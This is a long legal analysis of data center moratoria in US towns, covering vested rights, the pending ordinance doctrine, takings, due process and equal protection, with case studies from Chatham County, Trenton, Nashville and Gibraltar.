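By the time a council votes on a moratorium, a developer has often bought land, hired engineers and perhaps started grading. A developer with a vested right may still be able to finish the project under the rules that applied before the town changed them. That right can protect the project from an otherwise valid moratorium or a permanent ban.

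Buying land for a data center doesn't create a vested right, even if the zoning allowed data centers on the day of the sale. States differ on what else a developer needs.

### Permits, applications and the choice of rules

Most states require a valid permit and substantial spending in good faith reliance on it before a developer has a vested right to build. California applies this test strictly. In a 1976 case, the developer Avco had graded a coastal tract in Orange County, put in streets and drains, and spent more than $2 million with the county's approval. A new state law then required a further permit to build near the coast. The California Supreme Court held that Avco had no vested right to build without the new permit, because Avco had never received a building permit. A data center developer that has only cleared and drained its site would be in much the same position.

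Even after a developer has its permit, some spending does not meet the good faith requirement. A developer may fail it by pouring concrete around the clock in the week before the council votes, or by relying on a permit it knows the staff issued by mistake.

In other states, the date of a complete application determines which rules apply. In Pennsylvania, officials must judge a land development plan under the ordinance in force when the developer filed it. Bethlehem adopted new data center rules in October 2026, but on November 12 its planning commission voted 5–0 to approve a data center on nearly seven acres, because the developers had applied before the rules changed. Giella reported that the commission's chairman, Rob Melosky, told residents the old ordinance applied to that project. The developers said they would try to meet as many of the new requirements as they could anyway. They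 still need state approvals for sewer and stormwater plans before they can get building permits.

An application date is much easier to prove than good faith reliance. But using it puts towns at a disadvantage because it rewards whoever files fastest, so developers and towns often argue about whether an application was complete. New Jersey also generally applies the rules in force on the date of a complete application, except for health and safety rules. Hexa applied before Monroe Township's ban took effect, so the missing Pinelands certificate matters a great deal in its suit against the township because it bears on whether the application was complete.

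Under a North Carolina statute, a permit applicant "may choose which adopted version" of the rules will apply if they change between the application and the decision. The statute covers both state and local permits.

A moratorium complicates that choice. Under North Carolina's moratorium statute, if an application was completed before the moratorium took effect, the protection applies "when permit processing resumes". On a natural reading, the developer keeps the old rules but has to wait for the moratorium to end. Developers dispute this because, under the permit choice statute, an applicant who chooses the old rules does not have to wait for the outcome of the amendment.

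The state supreme court had already protected one applicant from a moratorium in *Robins v. Town of Hillsborough* (2007). Robins had applied to build an asphalt plant. While a town board was still considering the application, Hillsborough imposed a moratorium and then banned such plants. The court held that Robins was entitled to a decision under the rules in force at the time of the application. *2007 North Carolina Land Use Litigation* (Owens, 2008) indexes the case under both vested rights and moratoria.

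### The pending ordinance doctrine

Under the pending ordinance doctrine, a town can apply a rule that it had proposed but not yet adopted when the developer applied. Florida lawyers call a similar idea "zoning in progress". The doctrine protects towns from the usual rush to file before a new rule is adopted, and a developer who applies after public notice has little basis for claiming surprise.

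The objection to the doctrine is that a proposal isn't law. The council may amend it, reject it or leave it on the agenda for a year, and the landowner can't build in the meantime. Courts that accept the doctrine therefore want evidence that the town is seriously considering a specific rule, such as a published text and an advertised hearing. A council member's remark that the town should "do something" about data centers would not be enough.

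Because Pennsylvania's version doesn't reach land development plans, a data center developer there can usually avoid it by filing that plan first.

### One project under each test

Suppose a developer buys land on January 10 and files a complete building permit application on March 1. On April 1 the town publishes a draft moratorium and advertises a hearing. The council adopts the moratorium on May 1, effective immediately. On June 1 a clerk misreads the moratorium and issues the permit.

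Under California's test, the developer has to stop because it had land, drawings and an application, but no permit, when the moratorium took effect. The June permit doesn't help because the clerk had no authority to issue it. In a state that uses the application date, the developer can finish because it applied on March 1, before the town did anything. In North Carolina, the developer keeps the rules in force in March but may have to wait. The pending ordinance doctrine doesn't help the town because the developer applied a month before the draft appeared.

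The answers change if the developer files on April 15 instead, or if it gets its permit earlier.

| Rule | Applies March 1, permit June 1 | Applies April 15, permit June 1 | Applies March 1, permit March 20, pours foundations in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit and substantial spending | Must stop | Must stop | Can probably finish |
| Date of complete application | Can finish | Can finish | Can finish |
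| Applicant's choice of rules | Keeps old rules, may have to wait | Keeps old rules, may have to wait | Can finish |
| Application date, with pending ordinance doctrine | Can finish | Must stop | Can finish |

The last column includes "probably" because the developer poured the foundations after the town had published its draft. The town would argue that the developer was trying to beat the deadline, and the developer would answer that it was building on schedule with a valid permit. The developer's best evidence would be its construction contracts, particularly if they set the April dates before anyone had proposed a moratorium.

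### ECO TIP West and Chatham County

ECO TIP West owns an industrial park of more than 400 acres in Chatham County, North Carolina, on land the county has long set aside for heavy industry. It plans a 750-megawatt data center there that would include cryptocurrency mining. The county adopted a 12-month moratorium on February 11, 2026, and told the company in March that its project was not exempt. The company sued on April 23.

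ECO TIP West's *Complaint* (2026) relies heavily on a document that the county issued in a hurry. In September 2025 the utility Duke Energy asked for proof that the zoning allowed a data center. On October 29 the developer's lawyer emailed the county attorney that the project would lose its place in the queue for power at 5:30 that afternoon. The county issued the document the same day. It said that data processing was allowed by right if the site was connected to public water and sewer, and otherwise needed a special use permit. The next day the water utility confirmed that it could serve the site, and the county's planning director confirmed in an addendum that the use was allowed by right.

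The company calls this document a "Zoning Permit", but the county titled it a "Zoning Interpretation" and the addendum calls it a "zoning compliance letter". The name matters because North Carolina law lists zoning permits among the development permits that protect a project from later rules. The company says the document immediately gave it a vested right, before it had spent anything in reliance on the document. But a letter confirming what the zoning code allows is not clearly permission to build.

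The company also argues that the document is binding because nobody appealed it within 30 days. If so, the county could not claim that the code didn't allow data centers in October 2025, but this would not settle whether the code must continue to allow them.

#### The $11 million

ECO TIP West attached invoices for $11,313,768. WilmerHale says the company claims to have spent this money in reliance on the zoning permit, but the dates in the complaint don't support that for most of it. Work on the site began in 2022. Nearly all the other permits in the complaint date from 2022 and 2023, and they cover demolition, grading, stormwater, water and sewer lines, a retaining wall and a driveway. The company probably spent most of the money well before October 2025, so it needs the earlier permits to count.

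The county could reply that those permits prepared an old factory site for any industry. The complaint describes each one as a permit for the data center, but the company's lawyers wrote that description in 2026. In the October email, the company's lawyer referred to a "purchaser" that was arranging the power supply, which suggests that another company might build the data center. That would not necessarily defeat the company's claim, because, according to the complaint, vested rights pass to later owners of the land.

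The company has a better argument under the moratorium statute. Unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety, a moratorium in North Carolina does not apply to development on which the owner has already made "substantial expenditures" in good faith reliance on an earlier valid approval. The statute does not expressly require the approval to name the final use. A grading permit might therefore be enough, in which case North Carolina law would protect developers far more than California law protected Avco.

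#### The application filed on the day of the vote

The company filed a site plan with the county's Appearance Commission at 3:09 p.m. on February 11, and the county commissioners adopted the moratorium later that day. Staff removed the plan from the Appearance Commission's agenda a week later. If the plan was a complete permit application, the company can choose the rules that applied before the moratorium, despite the late filing.

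The complaint weakens this claim by alleging that the Appearance Commission could neither deny the application nor require changes, so its approval doesn't look much like a permit. But the company says county staff had told it the review was required, and a judge may not want to let the county benefit from its own instructions.

The county's account has a problem too. When the commissioners asked on January 20 whether a moratorium raised any legal concerns, the county manager said it could if there were active applications or projects, but "we don't have that presently". According to the complaint, however, the manager had taken the company's urgent call about zoning in October. An online inventory, *North Carolina Moratoria*, lists interest in the company's site as the reason for the moratorium. If that is right, at least some officials knew the moratorium would stop the company's project.

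#### A claim that doesn't need a vested right

North Carolina also forbids local governments to "down-zone" land without the written consent of every affected owner. The statute defines down-zoning to include reducing the permitted uses of land. The company argues that the moratorium illegally started a down-zoning, because the county meant to use the pause to end by-right approval for data centers.

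If the courts accepted this argument, an owner could keep the old zoning without having applied for anything. The argument seems too broad to use against a moratorium, since the legislature expressly allows moratoria and local governments often adopt them to prepare stricter rules. It looks considerably stronger against permanent rules that no longer allow data centers on the county's heavy industrial land.

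#### The ruling

A state judge has since exempted the company from the moratorium, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The exemption doesn't free other developers to build, and in late August 2026 the public radio station WFAE (2026) listed the county's moratorium as running until February 2027.

The exemption may matter more to the company for protecting the site from new rules the county could write during the pause than for the time it saves. Duke Energy expected to have power for the project between 2028 and 2030, so the company might have been able to accept a one-year delay.

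Officials in neighboring Lee County seem to have reached a similar conclusion. They said in October that a moratorium could not stop a data center project already under way there, according to Sandhills News' *Lee County says moratorium can't stop data center* (2026).

### Prologis and Trenton

Prologis has firmer approvals in Trenton, Ohio, than ECO TIP West had in Chatham County. In 2025 the city amended its zoning to allow data centers in the relevant industrial district. It began approving plans for Prologis's 250-megawatt project that September. On December 16 it issued a zoning certificate, which Prologis calls a "formal determination" that the use was authorized. A neighbor appealed the site plan approval on April 29, 2026. The city kept issuing permits while the appeal was pending, and the appeal failed in June.

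Residents then sought a city charter amendment against data centers, and in July they filed a petition with 336 valid signatures. The city council refused to send the amendment to the voters because it thought the petition needed signatures from 10 percent of registered voters, or 820 people. The residents asked the Ohio Supreme Court to order a vote, and the company building the data center joined the case to oppose them.

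The court ruled for the residents on September 1. Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026) explains that the state constitution requires signatures from 10 percent of the people who voted in the last municipal election. Only 1,277 had voted, so 128 signatures were enough. The justices said the city had to hold the vote within 60 to 120 days of certifying the petition, though not necessarily on November 3. They were deciding an election dispute and did not rule on whether the amendment could stop a project with permits.

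On November 3, about 80 percent of voters approved the amendment, which included the 25-megawatt limit. *Issue 17 passed in Trenton, but unknowns linger* (Shakur, 2026) reports that within two days city leaders again faced the question of whether it covered the Prologis project. On November 9, lawyers for residents demanded that the city revoke the zoning certificate. Prologis sued in federal court three days later.

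#### How strong is the claim?

Prologis says that it has invested more than $42 million and that Ohio law protects a developer who receives valid permits and spends substantially in reliance on them. A 1960 Ohio Supreme Court decision may offer even broader protection. In that case, against the city of Oberlin, the court held that a city could not use a later zoning change to refuse a building permit to an owner who had met every requirement when applying. Prologis could cite that decision for any permit it properly applied for before the vote, even if it had not yet spent much in reliance on that permit.

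The residents' best argument on the facts may be about when Prologis spent its money. Its spending between December 2025 and July 2026 came after the zoning certificate and before the petition. Later spending is easier to attack, because by then the company knew that voters might prohibit the project. *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (Knobel, 2026) reports that the company was still building in mid-November. A judge might reasonably give little weight to anything it has built since the election.

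Prologis also describes the project as "substantially constructed". That claim needs proof, because $42 million is probably a small part of the cost of a 250-megawatt data center. But Prologis can have a vested right without having finished most of the work, and $42 million spent on a specific, approved project is much more than most developers can show.

#### Who defends the amendment?

The city has said it will defend the lawsuit, but residents don't trust it to do so. On November 19 a group of them asked to join the case, arguing that the city and Prologis are opponents only on paper and "share a common goal" (Nissley 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge*). Their suspicion is understandable, since the city approved the project, kept issuing permits during the neighbor's appeal and fought the petition as far as the state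 supreme court. No ruling on their request or on the vested rights claim is known.

### How towns answer these claims

A town's simplest answer to a vested rights claim is that the developer has no final permit. A large data center needs many approvals, and a developer will tend to present the first as if it covered the whole project, while the town will point to those still missing. This argument worked against Avco, which had approval for its tract and its grading but not for its buildings. It works less well in states where rights depend on the application date, and a town can't easily use it if its own staff caused the delay. Lordstown, Ohio, for example, refused to process a plan that a developer had already filed.

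Towns also say that a company that buys land, commissions engineering studies and pays a utility deposit before it has permission does so at its own risk, because it knows that the council may change the rules. This argument is persuasive for such early spending, but much less so where officials approved a project and then watched the construction for months, as in Trenton. Spending that doesn't create a vested right may still matter in a takings claim, where courts consider an owner's investment-backed expectations.

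A developer with neither a permit nor an application can argue only that it bought the land because of its zoning. Towns reply, correctly in most states, that owners have no right to a particular zoning classification. If every owner could keep the zoning in place at purchase, a council could rarely amend its code. North Carolina, which requires owners' consent for down-zoning, is a major exception.

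Developers who challenge a moratorium therefore have to be precise about the property interest they claim. In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a data center developer's suit partly because it was inconsistent on this point, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer may be able to correct the complaint and file again.

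A town or its residents may also argue that the original approval was invalid, but they usually have to do so quickly. Residents who first hear of a project when construction starts may be several years too late to appeal. In Pennsylvania, opponents of a data center in East Whiteland Township challenged a 2018 zoning decision and a 2024 plan approval. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that a judge had dismissed both appeals, calling the opponents' case late and "frivolous".

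### Why a moratorium should exempt approved projects

Exempting approved projects removes the plaintiffs most likely to win. ECO TIP West asked the county for an exemption twice and sued after the county refused. Its first claim asks the court to void the whole moratorium. The grounds include a drafting error, since the operative clause appears to pause "new zoning regulation" instead of development approvals. If the county had exempted the project, the company would have had little reason to look for that error.

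Refusing a project can be expensive for a local government even if its moratorium survives. North Carolina courts must award attorney's fees to a developer who shows that a local government violated the state's vested rights or permit choice statutes. ECO TIP West is also seeking damages under federal civil rights law.

Exempting permitted projects also makes the town's planning purpose more believable, because the council can say that it is writing rules for future applications. If it stops a single half-built campus, it will have more trouble explaining what it still needs to study before deciding whether to allow that campus.

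Exempting a project already under way is politically difficult, because it is often the one that residents came to the meeting to oppose. They may feel that the council has paused everything else. But if the developer already has a vested right, the council can't stop the project by leaving out the exemption. It can only make the developer prove the right in court, and the town may have to pay both sides' legal fees.

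A council can limit the exemption to the buildings and power demand it approved, so that a second phase has to wait for the new rules, and can let the exemption lapse if work stops. In North Carolina, a developer risks losing its statutory vested right after intentionally abandoning work for 24 consecutive months, which is why ECO TIP West stresses in its complaint that it never did so.

The ordinance should also say which approvals count, what evidence of spending the developer must provide, and who decides. Chatham County's attorney sent the company's request to the planning department, which rejected it without giving reasons. The company now argues that the department had no authority to decide. A short written decision from the authorized official, listing the permits and explaining why each did or didn't qualify, would have given the county reasons it could defend.

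## Takings, due process and equal protection

Developers who can't prove a vested right under state law often turn to the U.S. Constitution. The Fifth Amendment requires governments to pay for private property they take for public use. The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from depriving anyone of property without due process of law or denying anyone the equal protection of the laws. All three guarantees also bind towns and counties. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* reports that developers across the country have filed federal lawsuits accusing local governments of targeting them with moratoria.

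### What counts as a taking

A regulatory taking is harder to recognize than a county's seizure of a field for a road, because the owner keeps the land and loses only some freedom to use it. The U.S. Supreme Court applies a strict rule to extreme cases and a looser test to the rest.

The strict rule for takings comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). The Supreme Court held that a government must compensate the owner when its regulation removes all economically beneficial use of land, however good its reasons, unless property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots to build houses on. Two years later the state barred permanent homes there, and a trial court found that the lots had become worthless.

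A data center pause will almost never deprive an owner of all economic use of the land, as happened in Lucas. A farmer can keep farming, and the owner of an industrial lot can usually still build a factory. In Monroe Township, New Jersey, Hexa has approval for two large warehouses even though the township has banned data centers. A moratorium on all construction would come much closer to the situation in Lucas, so a council worried about takings claims has good reason to pause only data centers.

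Most claims therefore fall under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to put an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of it, and the city's landmarks commission refused. The Supreme Court considered three factors:

1. the economic impact of the regulation on the owner
2. how far it interfered with the owner's "investment-backed expectations"
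3. the character of the government's action

The railroad lost because it could go on using the terminal as it always had and earn a reasonable return. The court also refused to treat the airspace above the building as a separate piece of property that the city had taken completely. Likewise, a developer that owns 400 acres can't base its claim on only the 40 where the server halls would stand.

The second factor depends on what a buyer could reasonably have expected. DC Blox, an Atlanta company, wants to build data centers beside the Nashville Zoo. According to Axios' *DC Blox closes on property near Nashville zoo* (2026), it completed its $23 million purchase of the 23-acre site on July 16, 2026, despite heavy public opposition. Five days later the council of Metro Nashville, the combined city and county government, adopted a moratorium. Metro could argue that DC Blox knew the risk when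 it bought the site. The company has a decent answer, because an earlier occupant, Asurion, had run a data center there and the zoning administrator had ruled the use acceptable. But a company that buys during a public fight has weaker expectations than one that bought two years earlier without opposition.

The third factor, the character of the government's action, usually favors the town. Under *Penn Central*, courts are more likely to find a taking when a government physically occupies land than when it adjusts "the benefits and burdens of economic life". A moratorium on all future data centers looks like an adjustment of this kind, but one that stops a single applicant is more vulnerable to a takings claim.

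### Thirty-two months at Lake Tahoe

A town can't escape a takings claim just by lifting its moratorium. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the county had adopted an interim ordinance against building in a canyon where a flood had destroyed a church's campground. The Supreme Court held that if a regulation takes property, the government must pay for the time the regulation was in force, even if it is later repealed. The Court did not decide whether the county's ordinance was a taking, and a California appeals court later ruled that it was not.

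Developers cite *First English* because it makes temporary takings compensable. But the opinion does not decide when a temporary restriction becomes a taking, and it treats normal delays in getting permits and changing zoning as a separate question.

Landowners around Lake Tahoe tried to combine the two decisions. In 1981 the regional planning agency stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. Two successive moratoria lasted 32 months in total. The owners argued that *Lucas* automatically entitled them to compensation for those months because they had lost all use of their land.

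In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court rejected, by six votes to three, the argument that a temporary ban on development is automatically a taking. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that a court has to look at the owner's whole interest in the land, including the years after the ban. A temporary ban can't make land worthless, because the value returns when the ban ends. He also worried that an automatic rule would push planners into hasty decisions. The Court held that the *Penn Central* test applied instead, and the owners had not appealed the trial judge's finding that they lost under it.

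That judge had noted that the average owner at Tahoe held a lot for 25 years before building a house. Developers can fairly point out that a 32-month delay matters more to a company hurrying to open a data center in 2028. Stevens also thought that moratoria carry less risk of singling out individual owners because they cover everyone who wants to build. That reasoning is weaker where only one company has applied.

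Stevens wrote in his opinion that pauses of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism". Most data center pauses last a year or less, so the remark rarely applies to a first term. It would apply to the moratorium in Harvey County, Kansas, which will last more than 35 months if it runs to its end date, longer than the two Tahoe moratoria combined. The county would answer that it has stopped only one land use, whereas the Tahoe agency stopped almost all of them.

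Chief Justice William Rehnquist's dissent raised a point that the majority never fully answered. The "permanent" ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years before South Carolina's legislature relaxed it, while the "temporary" ban at Tahoe had lasted almost six by Rehnquist's count, which included a court order and a later plan. An owner who can't build during a ban loses the use of the land for that time, whether the ban is called temporary or permanent. Still, the majority's view is the law, and Columbia Law School reads the case as requiring courts to judge each moratorium on its own facts. It advises towns to reduce the risk by keeping pauses short, applying them only to future projects and exempting applications already filed. It also recommends a hardship exemption for owners who might otherwise prove that they had lost all beneficial use of their land.

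### What a delay costs

To illustrate the economic impact of a pause, suppose a site with approval for a data center is worth $60 million and investors discount future money by 8 percent a year. If a moratorium delays the project by *t* years and changes nothing else, the site's value falls to $60 million ÷ 1.08^*t*.

| Delay | Value of the site | Loss | Loss as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
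| 6 months | $57.7 million | $2.3 million | 4% |
| 12 months | $55.6 million | $4.4 million | 7% |
| 32 months | $48.9 million | $11.1 million | 19% |
| 9 years | $30.0 million | $30.0 million | 50% |

Courts have left owners without compensation for losses that were a far larger share of their property's value than the $4.4 million loss. Ambler Realty alleged that zoning in Euclid, Ohio, cut the value of its land by three quarters, and the owner of a Los Angeles brickyard lost 87.5 percent in a 1915 case. The *Penn Central* opinion cited both losses to show that a fall in value does not by itself establish a taking.

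*CCA Associates v. United States* (2011) is a closer match because the restriction was temporary. Congress had stopped the owner of an apartment complex from leaving a low-rent housing program for several years. The Federal Circuit put the loss at 18 percent, almost the same as the table's figure for a 32-month moratorium, and found no taking. It knew of no case in which a court had found a taking when the property lost less than half its value. The hypothetical moratorium would have to last about nine years to cause a loss that large.

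Some investors would demand a return of more than 8 percent from a risky project. At 15 percent, a 12-month delay costs 13 percent of the value and a 32-month delay costs 31 percent, well short of half. At 8 percent, DC Blox would lose about $640,000 on the $23 million it paid over the 133 days from the moratorium's adoption to its expiry on December 1, 2026.

#### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that the project can resume unchanged when the moratorium ends, but a data center can lose its customer or its place in the queue for electricity during the pause. If the $60 million site is worth only $12 million for other uses, and the pause prevents a data center from ever being built there, the loss is 80 percent instead of 7. In Texas, RCM Hill feared a smaller loss, because missing a grid deadline would add a year or more to its delay. At an 8 percent annual discount rate,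 a two-year delay reduces the site's value by about 14 percent.

A town would respond to such a claim by arguing that the utility's rules or the customer's impatience caused the extra loss. It might also argue that a lost lease is a business loss, not a loss of land. These replies are reasonable if the developer has only a general complaint about timing, but much less convincing if it has a letter from the utility giving the deadline and a lease that the customer canceled when the deadline passed. Even then, an 80 percent loss is smaller than the brickyard owner's.

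The $60 million figure is also too high for a company still waiting for a discretionary permit, because it is based on a developer that already has its approval. Land with only a chance of approval is worth less, so the company's loss in dollars is smaller.

The sum also doesn't account for a permanent restriction that follows the pause. Nashville's new rules don't allow a data center on the DC Blox site, so the company could argue that it has lost the whole difference between the land's value for a data center and its value for other permitted uses. Metro may end up paying for the land anyway. According to Akers in *DC BLOX Sues Metro Over Data Center Moratorium*, the council authorized condemnation, the forced purchase of property for public use, on August 4. If Metro goes through with it, DC Blox won't need *Penn Central* to get compensation, though the two sides could still dispute whether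 the price should reflect the land's value for a data center.

### When a pause is final enough to challenge

Federal courts usually refuse to hear a takings claim until the local government has made a final decision about the property. Towns use this rule against early lawsuits, arguing that they haven't decided anything yet. A moratorium seems to fit that defense because its purpose is to postpone a decision.

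In August 2026, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, made moratoria harder to defend in a case that did not involve a data center. Metro Nashville had put an indefinite hold on a permit application in 2022 from SW Nashville, a company that wanted to develop a vacant property, while Metro considered wider infrastructure plans. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026), the court called the hold "a property-use decision made, not a decision delayed". The company could therefore pursue its takings and due process claims, though the court did not decide whether either was right.

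A developer stopped by a moratorium can quote that line, but a town can respond that the hold in SW Nashville had no end date. A council has most reason to worry about the decision if it has renewed a moratorium several times, or if its staff have quietly stopped processing one company's application.

A waiver procedure also affects whether a decision is final. If a town offers waivers and the developer hasn't asked for one, the town can argue that it might have granted one. Wixom, Michigan, probably can't make that argument now. Its council rejected a proposed waiver from its six-month moratorium in July 2026, and Wixom Industrial One, a developer with 54 acres there, sued in federal court on August 7, according to *Developer Sues City of Wixom Over Data Center Moratorium* (Rajkovic, 2026). The claim Rajkovic describes is under Michigan's zoning act, not the Constitution, which shows that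 a lawsuit in federal court may depend mostly on state law.

### Due process and the missing property interest

A due process claim requires a protected property interest. The Supreme Court said in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) that a person needs a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to a benefit, not just a desire for it. The entitlement normally comes from state or local law.

A developer's case depends heavily on whether the code allows data centers by right. If it does, the developer can argue that it was entitled to the permit, but it has no such entitlement if officials may refuse. In *EJS Properties v. City of Toledo* (2012), the Sixth Circuit held that a developer had no property interest in a rezoning that the council was free to reject. The court ruled this way even though a council member had asked the developer for $100,000 for a group of local retirees.

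Hexa's lawyer in the Monroe Township case has acknowledged this dependence on local law. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a court must first decide whether the township violated the land use laws, and that if it did not, "that will hurt [our] federal claims". Hexa has one advantage over developers in the Sixth Circuit, because the federal appeals court for New Jersey and Pennsylvania has accepted land ownership as a sufficient property interest for some due process claims. But since 2003 that court has also required official conduct that "shocks the conscience", and a council's decision to give in to its voters is unlikely to meet that standard.

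#### A fair procedure

Due process has a procedural side and a substantive one. The procedural side concerns whether the government gave the owner notice and a chance to be heard. A council that changes the law for everyone doesn't have to offer each landowner an individual hearing. The Supreme Court held this in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), which concerned an increase in the taxable value of all property in Denver. Officials do owe a hearing to people they single out for individual reasons.

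Towns therefore describe a moratorium as a general law, while developers describe it as a decision about them. A town with ten possible sites and several interested companies can more easily show that its moratorium is general. If only one application was pending and the council discussed nothing else, the developer's description is more accurate. Even then, the council can usually defend itself by showing that it advertised a public hearing and let the developer speak. The developer has a much stronger case against an emergency ordinance adopted without notice.

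#### A rational reason

The substantive test is whether the moratorium is rationally connected to a legitimate public purpose. This is close to the deferential test the Supreme Court used for zoning in *Euclid*. Bommarito notes that judges don't ask whether a moratorium is the best or most efficient response. A council that wants time to study generator noise has a rational reason for a moratorium even if it could have copied another town's noise limits in a week.

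A moratorium can violate state law without violating the U.S. Constitution. Imperial County's first moratorium failed because California requires specific findings of a current and immediate threat. A federal judge applying the rational basis test could have upheld the same ordinance, because concern about a 330-megawatt project near homes is a plausible reason for a pause.

### DC Blox and the October dismissal

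In October 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a moratorium suit that the data center developer DC Blox had brought against Metro Nashville. DC Blox had applied for a building permit on May 29, before Nashville had any rules specifically for data centers. On July 21, the Metro Council adopted new regulations and a moratorium that ran until December 1. The company sued on August 11, asking the court to declare the new rules unlawful, order Metro to process its permits and award damages.

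DC Blox alleged violations of due process and equal protection, according to Techstrong IT, a trade publication. The company also argued that its project was vested under Tennessee law. The judge dismissed the suit without prejudice on October 7. Law360 reported that he did so partly because the company was inconsistent about its property interest. The judge also denied a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the moratorium while the case continued.

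News accounts disagree about how much of the suit the judge dismissed. Akers, in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*, says the court "largely dismissed" it. Byrom (2026), in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*, a short item on a radio station's website, says the judge dismissed three of nine claims and gave the company 21 days to explain them better. Akers's account is more consistent with Law360's, but according to both Akers and Byrom, DC Blox could try again.

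A developer could easily be inconsistent about which property right it is asserting. It might claim a right to a permit, a right to use the land as a data center, or simply ownership of the land, and each claim needs different proof. Nashville Banner's *DC Blox sues Metro over new regulations delaying data center* reported that the suit argued the company had already secured the necessary permits. But Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026) reported the company's complaint that Metro was not processing its demolition, grading and building permits. Both statements could be true of different permits, but a judge would need to know which ones the company was relying on.

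Metro officials disagreed about the company's rights. The zoning administrator, Joey Hargis, told the zoning appeals board in November that he had to apply the rules in force when DC Blox applied (Elliott, *Nashville data center moratorium expiring as fight over zoo project reignites*, 2026). The zoo and a council member, Courtney Johnston, appealed. On December 3 the board sided with them and found no vested right (Focal News, *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo*, 2026). DC Blox's lawyer, Doug Sloan, said at that hearing that the company was "vested in a use", not in a building permit. That claim is clearer than the one the judge seems to have had in October, though the board's decision makes it harder to prove.

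The company can appeal that decision to a state court, and a win there would give it a much better basis for a federal due process claim. The October ruling helps other towns only modestly, because a developer with a clear claim to a by-right permit could avoid the same mistake in its complaint. A federal judge was due to hear further arguments in the case on December 1, but the result is not known.

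### Data centers and warehouses

Equal protection requires a government to treat similar people alike or have an adequate reason for treating them differently. Courts don't give data center companies special protection, so a rational reason is enough. Under *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the government doesn't have to prove what its reason was, and the challenger must rule out every reason a legislature could plausibly have had.

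A council that pauses data centers but not warehouses can meet this standard easily. A data center uses far more electricity than a warehouse of the same size, and its cooling equipment runs all night. A warehouse usually brings more trucks, but a town can tackle power demand first and traffic later. It can also let existing data centers continue operating. In *City of New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on pushcart food vendors in the French Quarter that exempted those who had worked there for at least eight years.

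DC Blox could cite Nashville's own classification of its project to argue that data centers and warehouses are alike. Hargis had classified the project as a warehouse, describing it as "overwhelmingly warehouse storage for computers", according to Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026). But he did so because the old code had no category for data centers, and he added that he would have called the project a data center under the new one. His classification therefore doesn't prove that the two uses have the same effects.

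Developers have a better precedent in *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985). A Texas city required a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities, but not for hospitals, nursing homes or apartment buildings on the same land. The Supreme Court found no rational basis for the difference and held that neighbors' negative attitudes could not supply one. Judges have been more willing to suspect prejudice against disabled people than against data centers, but a council whose only recorded reason for a moratorium is that residents hate data centers could face a similar challenge. It can protect itself with evidence about noise or power, whereas Cleburne had no comparable evidence about the group home.

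### A class of one

A landowner can bring an equal protection claim without belonging to a wider group. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), Grace Olech asked an Illinois village to connect her home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot easement, a strip of her land it could use, although it had asked other owners for only 15 feet. She believed officials were punishing her for an earlier lawsuit. The Supreme Court let her case proceed, holding that a person can sue as a "class of one" if the government intentionally treated them differently from others in a similar situation and had no rational basis for doing so.

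Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but worried that the rule could turn ordinary zoning disputes into constitutional cases. Olech's allegation of ill will reassured him. Lower courts share his worry and usually require plaintiffs to be very similar to the people they say were treated better.

DC Blox says that Metro kept processing another data center's pending application while freezing its own, a comparison that most developers can't make. If the two projects had reached the same stage, Metro will need to explain why it treated them differently. The other project might have been smaller, farther from neighbors or further along in the permit process, and any of these could be a rational reason. DC Blox also cites public comments by Mayor Freddie O'Connell and Johnston, the council member, as evidence that Metro targeted its project. The complaint alleges that officials used "every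 tool" they could.

Such remarks are of limited help to a developer, because officials who oppose a building for its location are making a land use judgment, even if they make it angrily. Pratt Land Development bought a property in Chattanooga in 2018 to build apartments. Neighbors organized against the plan, and the city council attached conditions to the zoning of that one parcel. Pratt sued, and a federal court in Tennessee ruled for the city. According to a summary on Midpage, a legal research site, Pratt lost its class-of-one and due process claims without a trial.

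After learning that Walmart planned to buy the Loesel family's land, the Michigan city of Frankenmuth limited the size of stores to 65,000 square feet. A jury awarded the family $3.6 million, but in *Loesel v. City of Frankenmuth* (2012) the Sixth Circuit set the verdict aside and ordered a new trial, partly because the jury might have relied on the city's hostility to Walmart. The family had to show that the city was hostile to them. A landowner whose buyer is an unpopular data center company may face the same problem.

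### Gibraltar, Michigan

Gibraltar, a small city on the Detroit River, has to defend a one-year moratorium against the developer Raeden. Raeden and Cal Realty, which owns the land, want to build a 100-megawatt data center on the former McLouth Steel site. It would use as much electricity as 80,000 homes. Raeden applied in February 2026, and the council voted for the moratorium on March 9, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *Raeden Says Michigan Moratorium Unlawfully Halted Gibraltar Data Center Project*.

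The two companies sued in federal court in August. They say existing zoning permits the data center and the "timing, text, and surrounding circumstances" show that the city acted specifically to stop their application. They want the city to review the application under the existing code (Petrus, 2026, *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project*). A spokesperson for Raeden said the lawsuit was about a process issue and not aimed at the community.

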